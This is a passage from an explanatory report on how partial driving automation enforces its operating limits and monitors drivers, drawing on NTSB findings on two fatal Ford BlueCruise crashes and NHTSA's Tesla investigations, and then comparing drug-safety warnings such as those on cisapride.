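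### How a car checks its own limits

Software compares current conditions with the operational design domain before partial automation switches on and while it is on. It matches the car's satellite position to a stored map to identify the type of road. A camera detects lane markings, and other sensors measure speed. Some systems also have thresholds for weather, or check whether dirt or glare has degraded a camera.

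When a condition isn't met, the maker can program one of several responses:

- The system refuses to switch on.
- The system drops to a mode that demands more of the driver.
- The system alerts the driver and hands back control.
- The car slows to a controlled stop, usually because the driver hasn't responded.

Refusing to turn on carries the least risk, because the driver is already driving. When a system hands back control during a drive, the driver may be looking elsewhere. The Cadillac in Singer and Jenness's experiment handed back control without notice when it reached the edge of its map. The maker could have had the car warn the driver a mile ahead, since the edge of a map stays in one place. Worn lane markings and fog banks are harder to predict.

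Stopping in a traffic lane can also be dangerous. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that two fatal American crashes involved Teslas stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped, so the public cannot tell whether the software stopped them as designed.

### What BlueCruise enforced and what it left to drivers

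Ford's BlueCruise enforces only some of its operating limits. According to the NTSB, the version in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E had two modes, hands-required and hands-free. Either would start only if the car was centred between visible lane markings and the driver was looking ahead and applying some force to the wheel. Both also had a minimum lane width and a limit on how sharply the road could bend.

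Hands-free mode also required the car to be on a Blue Zone road with a cruise speed of no more than 80 mph. If the driver accelerated past 80 mph, BlueCruise switched to hands-required mode, which worked up to 113 mph. In that mode, the first warning to hold the wheel came after 15 seconds without steering input, during which a car at 80 mph travels a third of a mile.

| Condition | How the 2022 Mach-E handled it |
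|---|---|
| Road type in hands-free mode | Enforced: Blue Zone roads only |
| Speed in hands-free mode | Enforced: 80 mph, then a switch to hands-required mode |
| Lane markings, lane width and bends | Enforced in both modes |
| Road type in hands-required mode | Left to the driver |
| Speed in hands-required mode | Capped at 113 mph |
| Posted speed limit | Left to the driver, with an optional aid that allowed up to 20 mph over |
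| Work zones | Allowed, though closed or narrowed lanes would usually end hands-free mode |
| Automatic emergency braking | On at each start, but the driver could switch it off and still use BlueCruise |
| Stationary vehicles above 65 mph | Left to the driver, and missing from the manual |

The steering depends on most of the conditions that Ford enforced, such as clear markings and gentle bends. The conditions that Ford left to the driver mainly affect whether the car can detect an obstacle and stop in time. The car failed to do so in both fatal crashes that the NTSB investigated, which happened on roads where Ford permitted hands-free driving.

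One was the San Antonio crash, and the other happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Mach-E in hands-free mode, travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, hit a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a Toyota, killing both of their drivers. The NTSB concluded that the Ford driver failed to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distracted, probably by her phone. It also named Ford's speed controls as a contributing cause.

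The narrowed lanes in the roadworks were still wide enough for BlueCruise, so hands-free mode did not end. The lower speed limit did not end it either, although the NTSB thought the camera should have been able to read the 45 mph signs. The stored map gave the usual limit of 55 mph. Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control used both the map and the camera, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. Investigators inferred that the feature was off, because even its most permissive setting would have held the car to 65 mph.

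Requiring that feature would therefore have had limited benefit. A car has about twice as much kinetic energy at 65 mph as at 45 mph. The NTSB accepted that the 20 mph tolerance lets drivers take responsibility for their own speed, but objected that drivers would first have to understand how poorly automatic braking detects stationary objects at night. It wrote that expecting this of them "is not an effective safety strategy".

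In April 2026 letters, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to keep automatic braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to set speed tolerances that reflect what the system can do and how complex the road is. Both changes would apply only to new vehicles.

### The Tesla Autopilot recall

Ford used a map to restrict where its hands-free mode works, whereas Tesla, in the earlier crashes the NTSB had investigated, relied on drivers to use Autopilot only on suitable roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States and can order recalls, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that the investigation found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part.

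On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars, covering every model equipped with any version of Autopilot. In its filing, Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that added more prominent alerts and more checks on the driver. According to the news site Teslarati, the added checks applied when drivers used Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, away from controlled-access highways or near traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were supervising would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

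The remedy made Autopilot stricter on unsuitable roads but still let drivers use it there. An owner who ignored the manual's advice about where to use Autosteer would be interrupted more often, but could keep using it if they responded to the interruptions.

An update of this kind reaches far more people than a manual does. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had remedied 90% of the cars by the first report in May 2024 and 98.8% by January 2026, leaving fewer than 24,000 unremedied. But part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could readily reverse it. A car therefore counted as remedied even if its owner had never turned on that part.

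NHTSA opened a recall query on 25 April 2024 to find out whether the remedy was adequate. It cited crashes after the update and its own preliminary tests of updated cars, and listed 20 crashes. It also wanted to know why Tesla had released other updates on the same problems without making them part of the recall.

Twenty crashes after the update show that it did not end the problem, but determining whether it made crashes rarer would require knowing how far people drove with Autopilot before and after it, and on which roads. As of early December 2026, the query appears to have no published outcome.

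Fatal crashes have continued. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more in federal records in November. The headline doesn't specify which system was engaged in each crash, which matters because Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) have different limits. Redactions in the records make it harder for outsiders to judge whether better enforcement would have helped.

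### Limits that the car has to notice

A car can check its position on a map in any weather, but it has more trouble detecting that glare or fog has degraded its cameras, because it may have to rely on those same cameras to do so. A second NHTSA investigation, into FSD, concerns this problem.

Tesla began removing radar from its driver assistance in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. With the change, it introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions such as glare or did not alert the driver until immediately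 before impact.

Tesla began work on an update to this software in June 2024. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA thinks the true number of crashes may be higher, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them.

The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. This stage typically comes before a recall, and the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

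Drivers' understanding is at issue here as well as detection. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. A driver who has read in the manual that glare degrades the cameras still doesn't know, when driving into the sun, whether the software can detect the road. The agency also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system.

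NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned the degraded-vision alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage. The report gives 12 August as the deadline for Tesla's answers. The July letter is the latest known official step, and no recall appears to have followed by early December.

Another investigation concerns FSD's behaviour on roads where Tesla allows it. NHTSA opened the case, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), in October 2025, and it covers about 2.88 million cars. Reuters (2025) reported that the agency had 58 reports of violations such as running red lights, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By December the agency knew of 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media, according to Asianet Newsable. Tesla then told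 NHTSA (2026) that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, and obtained an extension to 23 February 2026 for parts of its response. This case also has no known outcome. A geofence that kept FSD off city streets would prevent it from running red lights there, but would also remove much of what Tesla is selling.

### The NTSB's call and the makers' objections

Since 2017, the NTSB has asked carmakers to restrict where and when driver assistance works. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The road had junctions with cross traffic, unlike the highways Tesla had designed Autopilot for. The NTSB recommended that six carmakers add safeguards to stop partial automation from working in conditions it was not designed for. Ford was not one of the six because it did not yet make such a system.

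Tesla responded to NTSB staff investigating a later crash in Florida that limits of this kind do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. That is an accurate reading of SAE's J3016, but J3016 contains no claim that the arrangement is safe.

One objection to map restrictions is that they switch the system off on every unmapped road, including quiet ones where it would have worked well, so a tired driver there loses whatever help it gives. Maps also go out of date. In Philadelphia, the map had the usual speed limit instead of the temporary one. Overcautious checks also annoy drivers, much as phantom braking does, which gives manufacturers a reason to set loose thresholds.

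These objections are more about how a maker should draw the boundary than whether to have one. The harm from refusing to operate also depends on the condition. Barring hands-free driving on unmapped roads inconveniences the driver, but switching off lane centering in a bend because the markings have faded may cause the accident that the check is meant to prevent. In that case, it is better to warn the driver some way ahead.

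Another reason the NTSB prefers design to instruction is that it concluded that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either Ford crash or in any of its earlier Level 2 investigations. If so, a better manual would not have prevented any of these crashes. The crashes are few and unusual, but they are some evidence against the view that drivers mainly need better information.

In 2026, the NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what each system as a whole can do. No comprehensive federal guidelines exist. All four versions of the department's policy on automated vehicles deal only with Levels 3 to 5.

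### Rules in Europe and China

European authorities approve a system before drivers can use it. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets the requirements for Level 2 systems in countries that apply UN vehicle rules. The maker must declare the conditions within which the system is designed to assist, and the system must respond when it detects that it has gone outside them. Makers must also inform users of these limits and may not market the system misleadingly. The regulation does not restrict all partial automation to motorways.

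China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems in September 2025, intended to apply to new models from 2027. The draft covers both city and highway driving and focuses heavily on checking that drivers keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Neither measure resembles a rule that a system may run only on approved roads. The main difference from the United States is that a manufacturer has to convince an outside party that its system's operating limits make sense.

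Outsiders can't easily judge how demanding that is in practice. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) announced approval of FSD in the Netherlands in April, and EVwire (2026) reports that Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had followed by July. Popa notes that the Dutch file is sealed, so other researchers can't see which limits the regulator expected the car to enforce.

Performance tests can also influence where makers set their limits. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, has rated adaptive cruise control since 2024, and its tests include approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). A car that ignored stationary vehicles above 65 mph would do badly on the faster runs. The equivalent American ratings don't test cruise control.

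### Whether confinement prevents crashes

No published comparison shows how many crashes are prevented by confining driver assistance to permitted areas. Confinement stops drivers from using the system elsewhere, but they still have to drive those roads themselves. It therefore prevents crashes only if they crash less there without the system than with it.

The number of crashes that happen while a system is in use on unsuitable roads is not enough to tell whether restricting it there would prevent crashes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that owners use a system for 20 million miles a year on such roads and have 4 crashes per million miles, or 80 crashes. If they would have 3 crashes per million miles driving those miles manually, a restriction prevents 20 crashes, not 80. If they would have 5, it causes 20 more.

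Researchers would need crash rates for similar drivers on the same kinds of road, with the system on and off. The available records do not provide them. Ford's data transmissions did not include direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, so the company could be slow to learn of one. Nothing in the car recorded whether Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control was on. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the type of road in each crash, but it asked for mileage as totals by driving mode and model. Without the miles driven on each type of road, researchers cannot calculate crash rates by road type.

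The case for restricting where driver assistance works therefore rests on engineering judgment. It is strong where designers know the system cannot handle a hazard, such as cross traffic, that is common on one kind of road and rare on another. It is weaker where the permitted and forbidden roads differ mainly in whether someone has mapped them.

### Whether confinement makes drivers more confident

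When driver assistance works only on certain roads, drivers may assume that it is reliable there. Those who do will supervise it less closely on those roads, which could offset some of the restriction's benefit. In the invented example, suppose the owners also drive 100 million miles on permitted highways, with 1 crash per million miles. If the restriction raised that rate by 20%, it would add 20 crashes and cancel the entire gain.

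The survey of regular users is consistent with this worry but doesn't establish it. Super Cruise, which General Motors restricted to mapped highways, had the most users who were comfortable not watching the road, but it was also the only hands-free system of the three. Autopilot, which had much looser restrictions, was not far behind. Many of its users were also comfortable using it on local roads, a kind of mistake that a geofence makes harmless by preventing the system from operating there.

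Restricting a system to roads where it seldom fails could also make drivers less attentive, because they would encounter fewer of the small failures that remind them to watch.

Researchers could measure the effect by lending similar drivers the same car, with the geofence on for only half of them, and comparing where the two groups look on highways that both can use. Until someone does this, makers have no basis for assuming that drivers are more attentive inside the permitted area than outside it. Both Ford drivers were inside the permitted area when they crashed, and the camera meant to check where they were looking did not prevent either crash.

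## Driver monitoring, reminders and lockouts

In the five seconds before each of the two BlueCruise crashes, Ford's monitoring system classed the driver as attentive, but the NTSB concluded that both drivers were distracted. The systems were working as designed, so the problem was the software's criteria for attention.

Driver monitoring means sensing a driver's hands or gaze to judge whether they are supervising the automated system. A map can restrict hands-free driving to suitable roads, but the car needs another way to check that the driver is watching the road.

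### From sensor to lockout

Most monitoring systems work as a loop:

1. A sensor measures something the driver does, such as turning the wheel slightly or looking ahead.
2. Software applies a rule for inattention, usually a timer that restarts whenever the sensor registers the required behaviour.
3. If the timer runs out, the car gives a reminder, then makes it more insistent.
4. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows down.
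5. Some cars then impose a lockout for a set period or the rest of the trip.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Finding windows of opportunity* that makers start with a mild reminder so that it doesn't annoy drivers or startle them into swerving or braking hard. Later stages add sounds or vibration because people are more likely to respond to several signals at once, and a driver looking elsewhere won't see a message on a screen. Slowing the car reduces the severity of any collision and puts pressure on drivers who ignore alerts. Most systems keep steering while the car slows, and some call for help.

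The table compares the systems in the cars that Mueller and colleagues studied and in the Fords that crashed.

| Stage | Tesla Autopilot, 2020 Model 3 | Ford BlueCruise in hands-free mode, 2022 Mach-E |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Turning force (torque) on the wheel | Camera facing the driver |
| First reminder | Message and flashing blue light | After 5 seconds of looking away: message and chime, or message alone if the driver is looking at the instrument display |
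| Escalation | One tone after up to 15 seconds, then two | A chime 3 seconds later if there was none at first, then continuous sound and vibration |
| Last resort | Continuous tone, slowdown and lockout for the rest of the drive | Braking to about 6 mph or to a stop |

### Hands or eyes

A torque sensor measures turning force on the steering wheel, not touch, so a driver whose hands rest lightly on the wheel can get a reminder, while one who nudges it with a knee can avoid it. The sensor also can't detect whether the driver is looking at the road. On the trip that ended in the 2016 Williston crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the sensor registered torque for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB asked six carmakers that relied on torque alone to develop a better method, and considers five of their responses acceptable so far.

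A gaze camera comes closer to measuring supervision. Software in the Mach-E assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the centre screen or the footwell, and counts the driver as attentive only when looking at the windscreen. But a driver can look at the road without taking it in. In two of Volvo's test-track experiments, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, and a gaze camera would presumably have classed them as attentive.

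### Fourteen drivers and a timer

Mueller and colleagues, from IIHS and MIT, studied 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before, and each had about an hour and a half of training. The data cover 1,233 trips and 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. The system issued 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. Only 72 went beyond the first stage, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

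| Week | Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The rates are estimates that allow for differences between drivers. Drivers also ended first-stage reminders sooner, after about 3.5 seconds in the first week and 3.1 in the fourth. However, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.8 seconds to put them back in both weeks, and in the fourth week they let go again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped.

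The main cause of the reminders also changed. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of about 80% of reminders, so most occurred because the sensor failed to register a light hold. By the fourth week, the share was 43%. Applied to the rates in the table, these shares imply that first-stage reminders to drivers with both hands off the wheel rose from about 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles. This estimate is rough because some of the video was unusable, but it suggests that hands-off driving increased by far more than the 26% rise in reminders.

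Changes in where drivers looked are less clear. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers spent looking down or over the shoulder rose by 9 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, as did the share they spent on activities such as using a phone, eating or talking to a passenger. But the share they spent looking at the car's central screen fell by 8 points, so the total time they spent looking away from the road hardly changed. About a third of first-stage reminders had no usable record of the driver's gaze. Mueller and colleagues also measured gaze and activities only during reminders and for up to 10 seconds before and after, so the results can't show how attentive drivers were over whole trips.

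The reminders drew drivers' eyes off the road, because the Model 3 shows them on its central screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it.

### Exploiting the timer or learning from it

Harkey, of IIHS, takes the study as evidence that drivers exploit the rule. He said that if drivers learn from a system that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that. The increase in hands-off reminders and how quickly drivers let go again both support his view.

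Mueller draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same data. She calls escalating reminders "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", but adds that better safeguards are needed to ensure the change is towards attentive driving. Long lapses, which are probably the most dangerous, became rarer. If drivers can learn a poor rule within a week or two, they could presumably learn a better one.

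Both readings fit the results, because drivers learned to supply the steering-wheel torque that Autopilot checked for. The study tested only one rule, so it cannot show that a camera would have led the same drivers to watch the road. It also had no comparison group without reminders, so some of the change may have come from drivers getting used to the car.

There is even less evidence on lockouts. Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12, so the weekly decline may mostly reflect one person. Mueller and colleagues plausibly conclude that lockouts are an effective deterrent, but they can't separate that driver's response to the lockouts from growing familiarity with the alerts.

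Lockouts also happened to drivers who had a hand on the wheel. The video showed the driver's hands in nine of the 16 cases, and in eight of those a hand was already on the wheel when the first reminder appeared. This doesn't make the lockouts unfair, since a driver who was paying attention would normally have noticed the warnings before the car slowed down.

### San Antonio: five seconds of glances

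At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, the Ford driver in San Antonio was following directions to a charging station. Traffic was light, and the highway was straight and lit. The stopped Honda was in his line of sight for about 12 seconds, and a driver ahead of him had changed lanes in time to avoid it. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The Ford's monitoring module saved the last five seconds of his gaze:

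| Where he was looking | Duration |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver looked away from the road for 4.0 of the 5 seconds. Ford's timer triggered an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a look at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted it. His longest look at the screen was 1.6 seconds, so the timer never came close to running out. Under that rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96% of the time looking away without an alert.

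A glance that short does little to help a driver spot a stopped car. The NTSB cites a laboratory experiment in which only 1% of road scenes contained a hazard, and people missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time after a brief view. A driver on a quiet highway at night has just as little reason to expect a stopped car.

Euro NCAP applies a stricter standard to cars that seek its top rating. The comparison comes from the NTSB's summary of the rules.

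| Rule | Ford Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous look away before an alert | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | 10 seconds in total within any 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |

Applying the 10-second rule to the San Antonio crash requires data from more than the last five seconds. Data the car sent to Ford show alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each alert came after the driver had looked away continuously for at least 5 and possibly 8 seconds. The NTSB adds these two periods to the final 4 seconds and concludes that the driver was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

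That total is slightly too high for a 30-second window, because only the last second of the look away that triggered the first alert falls within it. Counting only the time inside the window gives between 10 seconds (1 + 5 + 4) and 13 seconds (1 + 8 + 4), and both figures reach Euro NCAP's limit. The two long looks away alone add up to at least 10 seconds within the 30 seconds before the second alert, so the rule could have flagged the pattern at least 8 seconds before impact.

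This assumes that the driver never looked at the road for two seconds in between, because a look that long would have restarted the count. He didn't in the last five seconds, but there is no gaze record for most of the time between the two alerts, or for the three seconds after the second. A two-second look during the unrecorded time between the alerts would have reduced the total at impact to between 9 and 12 seconds, which is close to the limit. A two-second look in the three seconds after the second alert would have reduced it to 4 seconds, and the rule would not have flagged the final glances.

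The Honda was already in his line of sight during that second gap. If he looked ahead for two seconds then and still failed to react, the 10-second rule would probably not have prevented the crash. If he didn't look ahead for that long, the rule would have required a longer look at the road than Ford's did, while he could still have braked or steered.

Euro NCAP's limit on how long a driver can continuously look away does not depend on that assumption. It would have triggered the second alert at least two seconds sooner, about 10 to 13 seconds before impact. But the driver had already received two alerts in half a minute and gone back to the screen each time, so a third might not have worked any better.

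Drivers could also learn to work around Euro NCAP's rule. They could still look away roughly four-fifths of the time if they broke up longer looks away with brief glances at the road and looked ahead for two seconds whenever their total time looking away neared 10 seconds. The rule would at least make them look at the road regularly for long enough to notice something.

### Philadelphia: eyes forward, attention elsewhere

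The Ford driver in Philadelphia received one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash. Three seconds later the system detected her eyes on the road again, and it classified her as looking ahead throughout the last five seconds before impact. A monitoring camera image taken two seconds before impact shows her facing forward and holding a dark object that resembles a phone.

The camera faces the driver, so it can measure the direction of her gaze but can't see everything in her line of sight. NTSB investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E. When their test driver looked at a phone in line with the road, the system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen. Euro NCAP's standard requires cars to detect phone use, which suggests makers can reduce this weakness.

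Detecting the phone would not have addressed the driver's drinking. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol level was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal limit of 0.08. Ford had not designed the system to detect impairment. The board repeated its call for new cars to have technology that detects alcohol impairment and can prevent or limit driving.

An alert would also have had to come early. At her speed, the road layout gave a clear view of the stopped cars for only about five seconds, compared with nearly eight at the 45 mph limit. A car ahead of her swerved around them shortly before the crash and may have blocked her view for part of those five seconds.

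Despite these failures, the NTSB considers Ford's combination of a gaze camera and a torque sensor better than a torque sensor alone. It asked Ford to revise the monitoring in new vehicles to count accumulated short glances, distinguish the road from objects in front of it, and alert drivers sooner.

### Ratings and rules

IIHS began rating these safeguards in March 2024. In its tests, a car should start two kinds of alert within 10 seconds of the driver becoming inattentive, and add a third or begin slowing down before 20 seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car should start slowing down within 35 seconds, call for help, and lock the driver out of the automated system for the rest of the drive.

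According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), one of the first 14 systems earned an acceptable rating, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The acceptable one, Teammate in the Lexus LS, gave visual and audible alerts after four seconds and began slowing after 16. Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. Only General Motors' Super Cruise met all the requirements for emergencies, and three systems took no emergency action, however long the driver ignored their alerts.

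Ford's two systems met every requirement for reminders and very nearly met those for monitoring, but the Mach-E still received a poor overall rating, which also covers emergency procedures and whether drivers can use the system with automatic braking switched off. Passing the reminder test is limited evidence of good monitoring. In IIHS's example, the test driver looks away continuously, whereas the driver in San Antonio kept glancing back.

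The ratings apply to particular models and software versions, and makers may have improved their systems since. The two Tesla systems, for instance, ran software from before the December 2023 recall. Harkey pointed out that in each category at least one system did well, so makers already had the means to fix the weaknesses, in some cases with a software update.

A rating puts pressure on makers but doesn't bind them. By contrast, the European Union has required systems that monitor gaze and warn of distraction in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026, according to the NTSB. The systems must work during manual driving as well as partial automation.

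The United States has no equivalent requirement. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards together. In 2025 NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE International had shown no interest, but that NHTSA could develop standards without SAE. The NTSB now wants NHTSA to require monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, including warnings when short glances away from the road add up.

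### Whether drivers accept lockouts

Many regular users find reminders only mildly annoying but dislike lockouts far more, according to earlier research that Mueller and colleagues cite. That dislike makes lockouts a stronger deterrent, since a driver who hardly minds a reminder has little reason to avoid the next one. It also gives manufacturers a commercial reason to omit lockouts or make them rare.

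Drivers may accept a penalty more readily if they understand it, but many don't understand it. Mueller and colleagues note that even owners of cars with the feature often misunderstand it. In their study, three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds on at least one occasion. These drivers had either not read or not understood the message the car had already displayed, which said that the steering feature was unavailable for the rest of the drive.

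False alarms could also make drivers less willing to accept lockouts. About half of the first-stage reminders with usable video began when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers who often get reminders they think are undeserved may stop taking them seriously, and will probably resent losing the feature if one escalates to a lockout.

Locking a driver out of partial automation appears to add little safety risk. There is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, according to IIHS's *partial automation safeguards*, so a driver who loses it for the rest of a trip mainly loses a convenience. The exception is a driver who was unresponsive because of illness or exhaustion and should not be driving manually either, which is a good reason for the car to call for help as well as withdraw the feature.

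### Whether monitoring prevents crashes

Fewer escalations or longer looks at the road should reduce crashes, but neither is a measure of crashes. Mueller and colleagues did not assess the consequences of the changes they saw. They also can't say whether many short lapses are safer than a few long ones. A long lapse is riskier than a short one, but frequent short lapses can leave the driver with little useful attention in between.

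American crash reports can't establish whether one maker's driver monitoring works better than another's. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems, about 85% of the total, while nine other makers reported fewer than 10 each. The NTSB attributes much of the gap to differences in how makers learn of crashes. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data transmitted by its cars. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators contacted the company.

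The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify their makers of serious crashes and to record driver alerts. When a maker shortens an alert timer through a software update, researchers could use those records and the miles driven with each system to compare crashes per mile before and after the change, among the same owners and on the same kinds of road.

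## Medicines: where warnings gave way to restricted access

Crash data can't yet show whether driver monitoring works, but researchers can use medical records to check whether doctors follow a drug warning. They count the patients who received a drug they should not have had, before and after the warning went out. For cisapride, a heartburn drug, these counts showed that a warning written for professionals had made almost no difference.

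### Cisapride and the doctors who were warned

Cisapride could cause life-threatening heart rhythm disturbances in people with certain illnesses or taking certain other medicines, such as the antibiotic erythromycin. Label changes and letters had warned prescribers about the danger twice in 1995, according to Guo, Jones and colleagues in *Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs*. In June 1998 the FDA determined that the drug was contraindicated in these patients, meaning they should not take it, and added this to the boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. The manufacturer, Janssen, wrote to health professionals again.

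*Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) compared the year before this action with the year after, using records from two managed care organisations and a state Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. The study included 24,840 cisapride users in the first year and 22,459 in the second, with some patients in both groups.

| Site | Users with a contraindication, year before | Users with a contraindication, year after |
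|---|---|---|
| A (managed care) | 26% | 24% |
| B (managed care) | 30% | 28% |
| C (Medicaid) | 60% | 58% |

The first column is a baseline, not a count of doctors' errors, because the FDA ruled only at the end of that year. The prescribing in the second column is harder to excuse. Smalley and colleagues found only minor reductions even among new users, so any reluctance to stop a drug that a patient seemed to tolerate would explain only part of it.

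The records don't show why doctors kept prescribing it. Some may have understood the letter but not known about a medicine another doctor had prescribed, or may have decided that the benefit justified the risk. Clearer wording would not have helped in either case.

The FDA had correctly identified which patients were at higher risk. According to the trade magazine PharmExec, an analysis of 270 reports of harm, including 70 deaths, found that about 85% involved people with identifiable risk factors. Those people were about 13 times as likely as other users to appear in a report if they made up 30% of users, and about four times as likely if they made up 60%. These ratios are rough, because doctors don't report every case and the analysts may have defined risk differently from Smalley and colleagues.

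A further label change recommended an electrocardiogram and blood tests before prescribing. By the end of 1999 there were 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythms, including 80 deaths, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride* (2000). Janssen announced in March 2000 that it would stop marketing cisapride in the United States on 14 July. After that, patients could get it only through a limited-access programme, and only if other treatments had not worked and they met defined criteria.

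This restriction did not depend on every doctor remembering a list of dangerous combinations, but it also affected patients who had been taking the drug appropriately. In the year after the 1998 warning, between 42% and 76% of users at the three sites had no recorded contraindication. Many of them presumably had to switch to another treatment.

### When a warning does change prescribing

Other warnings have had much larger effects. Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of FDA risk communications, covering 16 medicines or classes of medicine. A US government summary of their review, *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, reports that advice against using a drug in a particular group often led to large decreases in its use in that group. Use also fell modestly among people not at risk.

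Advice to monitor patients more closely worked less well. It increased monitoring only modestly and briefly, though it generally led doctors to prescribe the drug less. Carmakers' instructions to supervise a Level 2 system resemble this advice, because both require continuing effort instead of a single decision. Repeated warnings tended to have larger but delayed effects, and reduced new prescriptions more than existing ones. A third of the studies concerned antidepressants, so the findings may not apply equally to every kind of drug.

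How regulators word and send a warning also seems to matter. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* examined warnings issued in Scotland in 2004 and 2009 about giving antipsychotic drugs to older people with dementia. Prescribing fell, but the evidence that the warning caused the fall is much stronger for 2004 than for 2009. The researchers link this difference to how the warnings were designed and distributed, and note that earlier research had found warnings more effective when they clearly specify what prescribers should do. With only two warnings, issued five years apart, they could not isolate the effect of wording.

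A warning can also cause harm by changing behaviour. The FDA warned in 2003 that antidepressants might be associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour in patients under 18, and began requiring a boxed warning in 2005. It wanted doctors to monitor these patients more closely. Howell's *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* describes a 2024 systematic review which found that the warnings may instead have reduced mental health care and increased drug poisonings and deaths by suicide.

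Varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, raises a similar concern. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* found that prescribing in the veterans' health system fell after FDA warnings, which may have harmed public health if fewer people stopped smoking. The researchers could not separate the effect of the FDA warnings from that of the health system's own safety notices. These cases show why regulators cannot judge a warning's success by a fall in use alone. They also need to know who stopped using the drug and what happened to them.

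### Smaller packs of paracetamol

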